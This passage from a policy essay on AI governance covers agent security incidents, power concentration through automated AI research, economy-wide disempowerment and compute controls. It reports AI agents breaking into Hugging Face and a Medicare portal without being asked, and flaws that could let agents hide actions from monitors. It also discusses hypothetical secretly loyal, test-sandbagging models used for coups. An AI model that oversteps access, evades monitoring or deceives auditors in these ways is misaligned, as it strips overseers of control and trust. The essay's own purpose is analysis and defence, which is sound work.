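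OpenAI alone decided when the defences were good enough, and it didn't announce that training had resumed until 23 October. The day before, METR and Redwood Research had reported several further weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not verified this.

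Anthropic paused some of its own work in 2026 too, and OpenAI shelved a planned model release. These decisions covered only each company's own models, and none amounted to the industry-wide slowdown that some of the companies' leaders had begun to discuss.

Governments mostly responded with investigations. Besides the American inquiries into the Hugging Face attack, Australia set up a taskforce, began a forensic investigation and questioned OpenAI in parliament. The Australian government was also considering mandatory reporting of AI-related security incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome. In late November, when it released the Medicare documents, it was still planning dedicated AI safety legislation for 2027. That timeline isn't slow for lawmaking, but it would be slow during an intelligence explosion.

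Companies' internal incidents can therefore become public warnings and change how developers behave within weeks. In July this depended on a victim that could detect the attack and was willing to publicise it. In the Medicare case it depended on OpenAI searching its own records and telling the government. A developer that did neither could have kept a similar incident secret, and an attack confined to the developer's own network would have had no outside victim to publicise it.

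### Could frequent warnings breed complacency?

Small incidents might make people less watchful. If agents repeatedly break rules but do little damage, officials may come to see this as a routine drawback of using AI. OpenAI's staff made a similar mistake in June when they traced the alert to a known test and let the test continue.

The Medicare case could easily encourage the same attitude, because it did little damage. *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, in Information Age, reports that Services Australia rated the impact as "low" and the deputy prime minister called it "relatively minor". The agent apparently saw nobody's personal records, whereas a 2022 breach at the insurer Medibank exposed the data of about 9.7 million people. But the Medicare incident mattered mainly because an agent doing ordinary research had broken through a barrier without anyone asking it to. An agent that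 behaved the same way with access to a hospital's systems could do far more damage.

Repeated failures seem to have made OpenAI more cautious rather than complacent, at least for a few months and under intense public scrutiny. It continued testing after unauthorised internet access in May, but stopped training its most capable models after a limited case in September. By October the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. Nobody can tell yet whether this caution would last through a long series of false alarms, each of which could interrupt expensive research.

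Rating incidents by the control that failed, as well as by the damage, would reduce the risk of complacency. An agent that got past a barrier but took nothing would then score low for harm but high for the weakness it revealed in the barrier. Officials would also need to be careful about treating a fall in reports as good news. If Cotra is right that future agents may hide their actions better, reports could fall because developers had fixed the problem or because they had stopped seeing it.

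## Power concentration through automated research in one firm

The agents that broke into Hugging Face did something OpenAI didn't want. An AI system that does what it is told can also be dangerous if the person giving the orders wants to seize power and nobody can stop them. Automated research makes such a takeover more likely because it could give one developer far better AI than anyone else and leave fewer people inside the company to object.

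Courts, legislatures, rival companies and rival states restrain one another today. Chan and colleagues argue that these checks work only while no actor can "vastly out-think and out-execute the others", and that an intelligence explosion could give one actor that ability. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar examine the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to take over a state. They think this could happen even in an established democracy, and that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI developers are the most likely to attempt it.

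### A three-month lead

Suppose two developers are three months apart and both progress at today's pace. The leader then automates its research and starts progressing ten times as fast. Three months later, the rival reaches the point at which the leader sped up, but by then the leader has made progress that would have taken 30 months at today's pace. If the rival now speeds up tenfold as well, it will stay three months behind in calendar time, a gap equal to 30 months of progress at today's pace. If it can't speed up, that gap will grow by nine months of progress every month.

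A real acceleration would build up more gradually, but some researchers consider something close to this example possible. Davidson, cited by Forethought, estimates a 40% chance that better software alone would bring three years of progress in the first four months after full automation, nine times the recent pace. Three years is about the time between the releases of GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Davidson and Houlden give an illustration in which a software explosion turns 30,000 AI researchers at the level of top human experts into 30 million superintelligent ones, each thinking four times as fast as before. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers, so these figures are best treated as educated guesses.

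The 30-month gap also depends on the rival needing the full three months to reach the same point. It could get there sooner if ideas leaked, as they do when researchers change jobs or when a product reveals how it works. A shortage of compute for experiments could also keep the leader well below ten times today's pace. Either would shrink the gap considerably:

| Leader's new pace | Time until the rival reaches the same point | Leader's advantage, in progress at today's pace |
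|---|---|---|
| 10 times today's | 3 months | 30 months |
| 10 times today's | 1 month | 10 months |
| 3 times today's | 3 months | 9 months |
| 3 times today's | 1 month | 3 months |

If the speed-up is modest and a rival follows quickly, the leader ends up no further ahead than when it started. But the leader could try to stop its rivals from catching up. Forethought suggests that it might buy more chips, lobby for restrictions on competitors or even sabotage their training runs. Sabotage would be very risky for a company unless the government supported it or nobody could trace it.

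### Would anyone notice a growing lead?

A sceptic can reply that leads at the AI frontier have been short and that the leader has often changed. By April 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each topped the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult test of scientific knowledge. In a dataset that Forethought cites, four groups trained the most expensive models between 2000 and 2020, and more than twenty have done so since. The Chinese company DeepSeek came close to the frontier with relatively little compute.

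Forethought acknowledges this evidence but expects the number of frontier developers to fall. Few companies can afford to develop a frontier model, and the cost has been rising about 2.5-fold each year, even though the compute needed to match an older model has been falling threefold.

The record of short leads is good evidence about research done by people but weaker evidence about automated research, because AI agents don't leave for a competitor and take their ideas with them. The record also consists mostly of models that companies chose to release.

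A company with a large lead would have reasons to keep its best systems to itself. Stix and colleagues argue that withholding them can help a leader pull further ahead, and that some systems could be used only inside the company that developed them. Safety is another reason. Forethought expects that companies will probably not release their most powerful hacking and weapons-research abilities to the public, much as Anthropic offered Mythos only to selected organisations. Restricting access can be responsible, but it can also leave a few people with abilities that nobody else has.

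If a company kept its best systems internal, the public rankings might look the same as they do now. If its internal models were 30 months ahead, it could wait until a rival took first place, release something slightly better, and then wait again. Outsiders would see a close race in which the lead kept changing.

Testing every developer's best internal model on the same date would give better evidence. So would knowing how long each company waits between finishing a model and releasing it, and how much of its compute goes to its own agents rather than to customers. The evidence so far gives the sceptics some support, since METR estimated that internal models were only about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. If that gap grew while the public rankings stayed close, the sceptics' argument would be hard to defend. METR has already found that Anthropic's recent acceleration came from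 unreleased models.

Complete secrecy would be expensive, though, because a developer that hid a large lead would give up revenue it could spend on chips. Companies also want to impress customers and investors. OpenAI, for example, demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024, months before releasing it.

### Fewer people who can refuse

A chief executive who wanted to misuse a company's AI today would need help from engineers and security staff, any of whom could refuse, resign or call a journalist. Forethought points out that even dictators rely on soldiers to use force, civil servants to run the state and workers to keep the economy going. An AI workforce could remove that dependence, and a developer that automates its own research would probably be among the first organisations to have one.

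In one of Forethought's scenarios, a developer replaces its senior engineers with an AI system trained to follow any legal instruction. Some staff want it to have ethical limits too, but management persuades the company that these would hurt productivity. An executive could later order the system to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him, so that they would appear to serve their users while working for him. This order might be legal. Those models would then build the same loyalty into their successors, and the executive could also tell them to do badly on tests so that outsiders underestimated them.

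No other human would have to take part, so there might be no whistleblowers for a law to protect. Anthropic's figures on its own monitoring show that people already see little of what agents do.

The evidence that secret loyalties would work is still thin. Researchers have built "sleeper agents", models that hide their true goals until they can act on them. But Forethought concedes that the deception in today's models is basic and easy to discover, and that training it into a prominent model unnoticed would be very difficult. Detection methods should also improve. How well they work will depend largely on whether auditors have AI as good as the developer's and full access to the model and its training data. Auditors whose AI was 30 months behind would be at a serious disadvantage.

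Executives might gain special powers even without a model that is secretly loyal to them. They could demand a version without safeguards or monitoring, arguing that it would make them more productive, and assign extra compute to their own projects. A head of state could demand the same access in the name of national security. Employees would find it hard to stop either of them.

### Five routes to a coup

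Forethought describes four ways to stage a coup with military AI, as well as the ways AI could assist a conventional one. The routes need different conditions, so a measure that blocks one may do nothing about another:

| Route | What would have to happen first | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| A leader orders military AI to seize power | Armed forces deploy autonomous weapons that obey one person | Split command among several officials |
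| A developer activates a secret loyalty | Armed forces deploy systems built with compromised AI | Audit models early and buy from several developers |
| A small group hacks military AI | Armed forces rely on autonomous weapons, and the group has far better hacking ability than the defenders | Use the best AI to secure critical systems first |
| A small group secretly builds its own force | AI designs new weapons, and automated factories make them | Put weapons research and production under government oversight |
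| A leader uses AI to plan a conventional coup or weaken democracy from within | A few people have exclusive access to excellent strategic advice | Share that ability widely |

A small force can carry out a coup. Sixty troops removed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Such coups succeed when the rest of the armed forces don't resist. They are rare in mature democracies because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. Autonomous weapons would have no such loyalty unless someone built it into them. But as long as most of an army is human, a plotter with a few hundred drones would still face possible resistance from the human soldiers.

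The first three routes in the table depend on armed forces adopting autonomous weapons, which could take a long time. Forethought expects military competition to overcome the armed forces' caution, particularly if AI researchers are producing new weapons quickly. A war or the threat of one could also lead a government to deploy systems without proper testing.

A developer acting alone would have trouble turning superior AI into power. To gain military force, it would need materials, factories and robots far better than today's. To make money, it would generally have to sell some of its AI, which would give others part of its advantage. To win votes, it would have to persuade millions of people who also hear from its opponents, and faster research won't bring elections forward. Chan and colleagues worry more about targeted persuasion of a few key decision-makers, which would be faster. Hacking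 is also a shortcut, since the attack itself takes place on computers.

An alliance between the developer and a government would be more dangerous than an executive acting alone because it would avoid many of these difficulties. The government already has an army, a police force, tax revenue and the legal authority to give orders, while the developer has the AI. Without the alliance, the government could arrest the developer's leaders or cut off power to its data centres.

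### Remedies inside and around a developer

Several competing developers with similar abilities could check one another's systems for hidden loyalties, and governments could buy from more than one. Forethought adds that several weapons manufacturers aren't enough if they all use the same company's AI to design their weapons, since the designs could share a hidden loyalty or security flaw. But competition also encourages developers to automate quickly and spend less time on safety, and it stops limiting a developer's power if that developer gets far ahead of the others.

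Dividing authority within a company addresses the problem earlier. No executive or small team would have better research AI, or much more compute, than everyone else. Several people would have to approve large training jobs, and reviewers would compare logs of AI use with each person's official duties. The company's security would have to guard against its own senior executives as well as outside thieves. These measures need to be in place before AI takes over most of the research, because one compromised generation of models could corrupt the next. If an army tested a system only when buying it, the compromise might have happened years earlier.

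The obvious weakness of such controls is that a chief executive may be able to remove them. Forethought answers that many people who would seize power are opportunists, who would take an easy chance but wouldn't spend years creating one. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it. A company could make the controls harder to remove by writing them into contracts with its customers, or a legislature could put them into law.

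Sharing access would help outsiders keep up. Forethought proposes giving trusted groups the same access as the company's executives and the head of state. The groups could include the company's board, auditors, officials of allied governments and legislators from more than one party. A court could use the model to look for flaws in the government's justification for an emergency order. Chan and colleagues also want citizens and civil society to have timely access to AI that can help them detect, document and challenge unlawful uses.

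Strategic and legal advice is relatively safe to share. Hacking ability is riskier, so Forethought proposes using it first to secure governments, AI developers and their overseers, and then sharing it more widely. If an ability is too dangerous to share at all, trusted outsiders could still see records of who used it and for what. Access is also of little use without compute, because a court that can run ten copies of a model cannot keep up with a company that can run ten million.

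Another remedy is to train AI systems to obey the law, even when their owner or commander orders them to break it. This would preserve some of the protection that people provide today by refusing illegal orders. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring it for the AI they use. However, it is hard to decide what the law means when powerful people disagree about it, as they would during a coup.

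Forethought considers three ways an AI could interpret its rules and finds a serious problem with each. If the AI follows the intentions of whoever wrote the rules, the writers gain enormous power, because they might have intentions that nobody else can see in the text. If it defers to a committee or a supreme court, the members could stage a coup by ruling that they were in charge. If it interprets the text itself, someone may find a loophole that no human soldier would take seriously. Forethought recommends testing models on a huge range of unusual cases, including absurd ones, to find rules that fail as rarely as possible.

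Training AI to obey the law would leave gaps even if the AI interpreted the law perfectly. Some dangerous acts may be legal, and a model with a secret loyalty would only appear to obey. Armed forces may also be reluctant to buy weapons that can refuse an order. The training is still worthwhile because it would make an openly illegal order much harder to carry out, but it can't replace audits or divided command.

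Government supervisors have the legal power to inspect a company without its consent and to forbid it to develop weapons on its own. But heads of state are among the people most likely to try to seize power, and they could use this authority to favour an allied developer. Supervision should therefore involve the legislature and the courts as well as the executive.

Companies can restrain governments too. Forethought wants contracts for government AI to prohibit uses that would help someone seize power, and it points out that a government can't rewrite a supplier's terms by itself. But the government can threaten to take its business elsewhere, and that threat is much stronger when only one supplier is willing to refuse such uses. The restrictions therefore work best if all the leading developers insist on similar terms.

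### One national project or several developers?

A government worried about racing and theft might combine its leading developers into a single project. A commission created by the US Congress has called for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. With no domestic competitor to beat, the project could spend more time and compute on safety. It would also have fewer sites to guard, so it would be harder for foreign spies to steal a model or for an AI system to copy itself to outside computers.

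But the project would also be harder to check. No outside auditor would have comparable AI, so only the project could properly test its own systems, using AI that might be compromised. Without competitors, it would have less commercial reason to share its best models. The government and the armed forces would depend on one supplier, so a single hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect both.

Merging the two developers in the earlier example would remove the rival that was three months behind. If the next-best developer were a year behind, a tenfold speed-up would make that lead equal to ten years of progress at today's pace. Forethought thinks centralisation could create a lead of many calendar years.

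A national project may reduce racing only between companies in the same country. Chan and colleagues think an intelligence explosion could turn a state's modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals might threaten or take action before that happened. A national project could look to rivals like the start of an attempt to gain that decisive lead. It would therefore intensify competition between countries unless their governments had some agreement about what the project could do.

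Forethought advises against centralising AI development unless other risks make it necessary. If a government does centralise it, it should prefer a partnership with companies to full nationalisation and let several organisations sell access to the resulting models. Legislators, courts and ideally allied countries would oversee the project, and no single official would control it.

These safeguards conflict with secrecy less than they might seem to. A judge or legislator can use a model on a guarded server without receiving a copy of its weights, so wider access needn't make the model much easier to steal. The greater difficulty is political, because the people running the project would have to accept supervision from outsiders who could embarrass or overrule them.

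Keeping several developers while helping each of them improve security seems the better starting point. It would provide much of the protection against theft and preserve companies that could check one another's work. It would do less to reduce racing, since two secure companies can still compete recklessly. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare tools for verifying agreements on the pace of AI progress, which would let competitors slow down together without trusting one another.

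## Power concentration through economy-wide automation

Power could concentrate as banks, hospitals and ministries replace people with AI that anyone can buy, even though several developers at about the same level can keep one another in check. AI suppliers could gain power over their customers, the owners of machines and businesses could take most of the income, and governments could stop needing their citizens' work and taxes.

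### A few suppliers

Most organisations rent AI. A legal assistant, for example, runs on a language model, which runs on specialised chips in a cloud provider's data centre. Asad Ramzanali of the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator thinks policymakers have neglected the cloud layer. In *How to Regulate the Cloud* (2025), he describes Amazon, Microsoft and Google as supplying, investing in, buying from and competing with the same AI companies. By September 2025, Microsoft had invested nearly $14 billion in OpenAI, and Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic.

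Amazon has 29% of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20% and Google 13%, according to Ramzanali's *Why the Cloud Needs Competition* (2025). Their combined 62% is close to the share of passenger traffic held by the three largest US airlines, and far above the 35% of bank assets held by the three largest US banks.

A large market share gives a supplier little power if its customers can easily leave. According to *The Inference Bottleneck* (Besanson and Celani, 2026), a model supplier becomes a bottleneck when its customers can't switch without rebuilding and rechecking their products or accepting worse ones, it competes with them, and it can harm them without raising prices, for instance by slowing their service or withholding features. A company that has spent a year proving its medical software safe with one model would face this bottleneck if the model's developer started selling medical software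 too.

The known cases are fairly small. The US Federal Trade Commission found that one large cloud provider had put a big AI partner ahead of a startup when chips were scarce. Vanderbilt Law School's *New VPA Report Recommends Net Neutrality for AI* recounts that Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI might buy it. Anthropic's reluctance to serve a company that its main rival might soon own is understandable, but Windsurf's customers had no say in the decision.

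Today most customers could switch models or do the work by hand, but the second option gets harder as automation proceeds. An insurer that uses AI to help its claims staff can manage for a week without it, but an insurer that has dismissed those staff can't. An AI supplier's power can therefore grow even if its market share stays the same.

### Owners and workers

In the earlier example of a falling labour share, output doubled from 100 to 200 and workers' pay rose from 60 to 75. The owners' income would more than triple, from 40 to 125. They could spend it on more data centres and robots, which would raise their income again, or on lobbying. This could happen even if hundreds of AI suppliers competed and none made unusual profits.

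Rudolf Laine's essay *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* argues that AI able to replace workers would strengthen and entrench those who already have power. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the work people do. By capital, Laine means factories and data centres as well as money. At present, someone with money and a plan needs talented people, who can demand high pay or leave to start a rival company. If money could buy the same work from AI, people without money would lose their main way of earning it.

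The same owners might not keep their power. England's landed aristocracy began the industrial revolution with enormous wealth and still lost power to entrepreneurs. This suggests that existing investments may not protect the people who hold them, but a change of owners would do little to help people who own nothing.

### The intelligence curse

Governments and companies invest in people partly because people make them money. A state that educates its citizens can later tax their wages. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series from April 2025, that labour-replacing AI would remove this incentive. They compare the result to the "resource curse", in which countries rich in oil or minerals often have poor populations. A government that lives on oil revenue gains little financially from building schools.

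Outcomes in such countries vary widely. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned slightly over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and both had autocratic rulers. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, they fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that credible threats of revolt pushed most Gulf monarchies, Oman especially, to build welfare states. Drago and Laine, who cite this research, doubt that such threats would work against a government with AI surveillance and autonomous drones.

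*The Intelligence Curse* predicts that rulers who get their revenue from AI instead of people's work will have less reason to invest in their people, and that this effect will be stronger than the resource curse in oil states. Oil runs out, which gives rulers some reason to develop other industries, and oil states still need human soldiers, officials and engineers. AI could do those jobs and keep improving.

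One proposed warning sign is a change in where governments get their money. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, whereas Norway gets about 30% of its revenue from oil and Saudi Arabia about 75%. If rich countries came to depend on AI companies as heavily as these two depend on oil, the curse might be taking hold. Tracking this is useful because employment figures don't measure what a state relies on for revenue. But AI companies' share of revenue could also rise because voters had chosen to tax them more heavily and spend the money on schools, so the reason for the rise matters.

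### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that covers the economy, the state and culture. It doesn't require anyone to plot a takeover or any AI system to disobey. They build it from six claims:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People influence them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. They also influence them without trying, because these systems can't run without human workers, soldiers, taxpayers and audiences.
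3. As AI takes over those roles, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Some systems already reward harmful results, such as addictive products, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Trouble in one system spreads to the others. Companies that profit from automation can use the money to lobby for laws that favour more of it.
6. If this goes far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens to them, and may be unable to meet even their basic needs.

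Ordinary people influence what the economy produces without trying to, because they have wages to spend and businesses sell what they want. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of national output goes to labour. If most income went elsewhere, businesses would serve whoever received it, perhaps by building computing infrastructure for other businesses.

Each decision that contributes to economy-wide automation could be sensible. A company that insists on human approval for every purchase loses business to a faster rival. A student who expects AI to take over translation doesn't spend five years learning it, which leaves fewer translators and gives employers another reason to use AI. Governments have similar incentives to automate tax collection, policing and defence, particularly if rival states are doing so.

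Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than today, with less crime and better public services, but have little say over how their society develops. In absolute disempowerment, AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and many people can't afford necessities even though the economy is growing. Relative disempowerment would be harder to notice than absolute disempowerment because people could easily mistake it for success.

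Each step in this scenario is plausible, but the sequence could stop partway. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI progress will continue uninterrupted. For example, mass layoffs could lead voters to slow automation, or a financial crash could cut off its funding.

### Would people keep their bargaining power?

How much economy-wide automation concentrates power depends largely on whether production would still need people. Jones and Tonetti's work on "weak links", the essential tasks that limit output until they are automated, suggests that it might for a long time, and people who did the last of these tasks could charge a lot for them. This would protect everyone only if nearly everyone could learn those tasks.

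People could also have jobs but little bargaining power. If AI can do an hour of bookkeeping for 50 cents, no employer will pay a person much more than that for the same work. High wages might not be reassuring either. In a simple model by Kulveit and colleagues, where AI takes over every task within a fixed period, wages rise at first but collapse before automation is complete.

Some jobs may survive because customers want a human to do them. Parents will probably still prefer human teachers, for instance. Drago and Laine reply that someone must also pay for the schools, and that governments would have no incentive to. But voters could insist on it, as they do now. Drago and Laine's economic argument therefore depends on the political assumption that voters have already lost control of the budget.

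Pensioners have political power without working. Democracies pay them large sums because they vote and the law entitles them to the money. But their governments still depend on other people's work, and no democracy has yet had to survive in an economy where hardly anyone's work mattered.

Oil wealth is the closest comparison, and its record is fairly encouraging for established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti, whom Drago and Laine cite, found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already relatively democratic did not. *Institutions and place* (Orihuela, 2017) describes a growing consensus that resource wealth has mixed effects, which depend largely on institutions. Norway had a stable democracy and a capable civil service before it found oil, and its people have benefited greatly. But Norway still gets about 70% of its revenue from other sources,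 and people staff its army, courts and ministries. So while its success is good evidence that a democracy can manage a windfall, it is weak evidence that a democracy could survive if the state no longer needed its citizens.

Competition between AI suppliers would spread some of the gains. If ten suppliers offered similar models, prices would fall towards cost and customers would keep the savings. But cheap AI lowers the pay of anyone who competes with it, and among the companies using AI, those that keep people in charge lose out to competitors that don't. Strong competition could therefore weaken the suppliers while speeding up the loss of workers' bargaining power.

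### Rules for suppliers

In a 2025 talk, *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology*, Ramzanali compares cloud providers to American railroads, which by his account had 90% of the coal market around 1900. The railroads competed with companies that needed their trains, as cloud providers now compete with companies that need their computers. Congress required "reasonable and just" rates in 1887, then separated railroads from coal mining in 1906. This suggests that banning unfair treatment may not be enough while the carrier still owns a competing business.

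Ramzanali wants both non-discrimination rules and structural separation for the cloud. Non-discrimination rules would make providers offer similar customers the same access, prices and quality. Structural separation would bar companies that sell cloud infrastructure from owning AI models or applications that depend on it. Amazon, for example, would have to divest its cloud business, and the two companies couldn't share staff or directors. Separation is much more disruptive, but it removes the motive for unfair treatment, so a regulator wouldn't have to prove why a rival's service was slow.

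Neither rule would apply to companies that run data centres only for themselves, as Meta does. This exemption would spare thousands of ordinary businesses that own servers, but a developer could also use it to keep its models and computing in the same company.

*AI Neutrality* (Ramzanali and Rajan, 2026) proposes a similar duty for developers that sell access to their models. Congress would bar them from unjustly discriminating among similar customers in access, speed, cost and quality. The law would have to allow safety restrictions, such as Anthropic's decision to offer Mythos only to selected defenders. It would also have to stop developers from passing off commercial refusals as safety measures, which would require a regulator that can tell the difference.

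Interoperability would help customers leave a bad supplier. Ramzanali recommends making it easier to move data and connect services across clouds, where providers now charge high fees for taking data out. AI makes switching harder still, because an assistant becomes more useful as it accumulates a customer's files and past conversations. *Protocols and Power* (Moure, O'Reilly and Strauss, 2025) recommends open standards such as Anthropic's Model Context Protocol, which lets data move between applications and could help customers take their conversation history with them. Customers would still have to retrain staff and test the new model.

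The think tank ECIPE (2025) says regulators should target real harms rather than particular system designs, and public agencies should use several cloud providers by default. Using several providers would not require breaking up any company, and it would help agencies keep working if one provider failed or refused to serve them. Small businesses would benefit less, since few can afford to maintain the same system on two clouds.

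### Ownership and democratic protection

Rules for suppliers would do little for people whose work nobody needed. Broad ownership of capital would give them an income, but each person would need a very large stake. Norway's oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person. At an annual return of 3%, it could pay each Norwegian about $9,000 a year, which would help but wouldn't replace a salary.

Who controls the money also matters. Kulveit and colleagues warn that when a state redistributes the wealth from AI, it gains power over the people who depend on the payments and relies less on them for taxes. The article *It's the rents, stupid!* attributes much of the resource curse to patronage, the practice of rewarding political supporters with public money. A fund that officials could use in this way might make the problem worse. Giving citizens their own shares would avoid that, but people short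 of money might sell them. A better arrangement would be a dividend that every citizen receives by right, that nobody can sell and that a government can't cut in its annual budget.

To protect democratic institutions, Kulveit and colleagues suggest faster and more representative decision-making, laws that people can understand without AI, and human oversight of critical decisions. They expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the incentive to evade a limit grows with its cost and countries that adopt limits alone may fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

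That is a reason to be selective about which jobs to protect from automation. Keeping people as judges, police officers and election officials would reduce a country's economic output only slightly, and it would leave people in place who could refuse an unlawful order. Keeping people in military roles could do the country more harm if a rival automated its own armed forces. Norway's history also suggests that such protections should come early, while governments still need their citizens' cooperation.

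### The two routes compared

Concentration inside one firm and concentration through the whole economy would look very different while they were happening:

| | Inside one firm | Through the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly months | Years or decades |
| Visibility | Low, because the best systems may stay internal | High for layoffs and market shares, lower for lost political influence |
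| Likely holders of power | Executives, or a head of state allied with them | Suppliers, owners of capital and governments, or AI systems that nobody fully controls |
| Reversibility | Difficult once AI controls armed force or builds compromised successors | Easier at first, then harder as people lose skills, income and influence |
| Who could resist | Staff, boards, auditors, courts and armed forces | Competition authorities, unions, legislatures and voters |

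The slower route gives society more time, but it may never produce an event that makes people act. An attempted coup has culprits and a date, but if a legislature came to rely on AI so heavily that its members no longer understood the laws they passed, nobody could name the day it happened. Removing the people in charge would also achieve less, because their successors would face the same competition.

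The two routes share some causes. Chan and colleagues note that automating important state functions could, in the longer run, reduce the number of people whose cooperation someone needs to seize power. Automating police forces and ministries to save money could therefore make a later coup easier. Chan and colleagues also think the spread of AI could help preserve checks on power. This is more likely if customers can choose among suppliers and run the systems themselves.

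### When one firm leads in both

A firm that led in AI research could also become the economy's main supplier of AI. The revenue would help it stay ahead in research, and better models would attract more customers, even if it kept its best system for itself.

A developer whose models already processed a country's payments, insurance claims and benefit applications would have money and political influence that better AI alone might not bring. Ministers would know that shutting down its data centres would also stop people's benefits, so the developer could influence them without making threats.

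Requiring the developer to treat all customers equally wouldn't solve this problem, because it would still give itself better access than it gives them. Regulators would need embedded auditors to compare the models it sells with those it uses internally. Essential services would need a second supplier whose system they had already tested, and enough trained staff to run the most urgent work by hand. A court or government could then order the developer to stop without cutting off hospitals and pensioners.

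## Who can change the outcome, and for how long

Policy leverage is how much a government or other outside actor can change the outcome with the means it has. It depends on how many actors a policy has to reach, whether outsiders can observe what those actors do, what legal or physical means exist, how long those means keep working, and whether politicians are willing to use them. For example, a court can order a developer to stop only if it has jurisdiction over that developer, and the order does little good if nobody can check whether the developer obeyed.

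A weakness in one of these can cancel out strength in the rest. A president might have clear authority to halt a training run, for example, but that is useless if nobody outside the company knows the run has started. The two accounts have different weak points:

| | Research-centric account | Deployment-centric account |
|---|---|---|
| Actors to reach | A few frontier developers and their suppliers of chips and data centres | Thousands of employers, hospitals, agencies and software companies |
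| What outsiders can observe | Little without access to the developer's records | Layoffs and products, but often not misuse or failures |
| Means | Control over chips and data centres, but few laws written for automated research | Existing labour, safety, consumer and financial regulators |
| How long the means work | Possibly months once research accelerates | Years, though strict measures cost more as people come to depend on AI |
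| Political will | Weak until an alarming incident | Grows as more people feel the effects |

Deployment can have fewer targets than the table suggests, because regulators can reach many small companies through the few large ones they depend on. On 2 December 2026 the EU banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. Anyone can build such an app, and when a regulator removes one, another can quickly replace it. But according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the European Commission used a separate law that same day to question Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta about what they were doing to stop the spread of these apps.

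Political will is hard to predict under either account. President Trump had long argued that regulating AI would help China, but in November 2026 he announced that he and President Xi Jinping would set up "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) recounts that the announcement came at a time when growing technology outages had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. Voters from both parties had also opposed unrestricted data-centre construction in that month's midterm elections, but communities mostly objected to noise and pollution. A town that blocks a new data centre gains no control over how a developer uses the ones it already has.

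Even politicians who want to act may be too slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If research accelerates, a legislature's means of acting may stop working at about the time an incident persuades it to use them.

### Computing power as a point of control

Algorithms are easy to copy and hide. Computing power is easier to control because it requires specialised chips from a few suppliers, large buildings and a lot of electricity. A government can restrict who buys the chips, inspect the buildings or order an operator to cut off a customer. This is the main reason a research-led transformation seems easier to govern than one spread across the economy.

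Chan and colleagues want governments to consider closer oversight of data centres used for automated AI research, and to work out with operators and developers how to pause particular research jobs in an emergency. They would also require developers to run certain tests and systems on isolated networks, so that an agent couldn't escape or send out a copy of a model.

A targeted pause would take preparation. Someone would need to identify which computing job to stop, and have the authority to stop it without cutting off a hospital that uses the same data centre. A cloud operator may know how many chips a customer is using but not whether those chips are serving the public or running automated researchers. If the developer owns the data centre, the operator works for the company that the government is trying to stop. Inspectors would therefore need access to both the building and records of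 what the chips were doing.

The US already uses chips as leverage over China. In November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was still the best chip China could buy with a licence. But Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Chinese companies were ordering few H200s because they were trying to build their own. He thought they were probably many years behind, though he has an interest in presenting the policy as a success. If they catch up, the US will lose much of this leverage.

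Better software also weakens control over compute. Forethought's figures suggest that the compute needed to match an older model has been falling threefold each year. A law that applied only to training runs above a fixed size might not cover an equally capable model trained a year later, because training it would take a third of the compute. If the trend sped up tenfold, the same fall would take about five weeks, and after six months training would take less than 1% of the original compute.

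Limiting a developer's total compute would still slow it down, because it could do more research with more chips. Compute controls are therefore better at slowing the leading developers than at permanently keeping a particular capability from everyone else. They are most useful early, when only a few companies have enough chips to reach the frontier.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. The signatories, who later numbered 1,224, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls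 For Being Able to Pace*, they were asking for the ability to slow down later, not a slowdown now.

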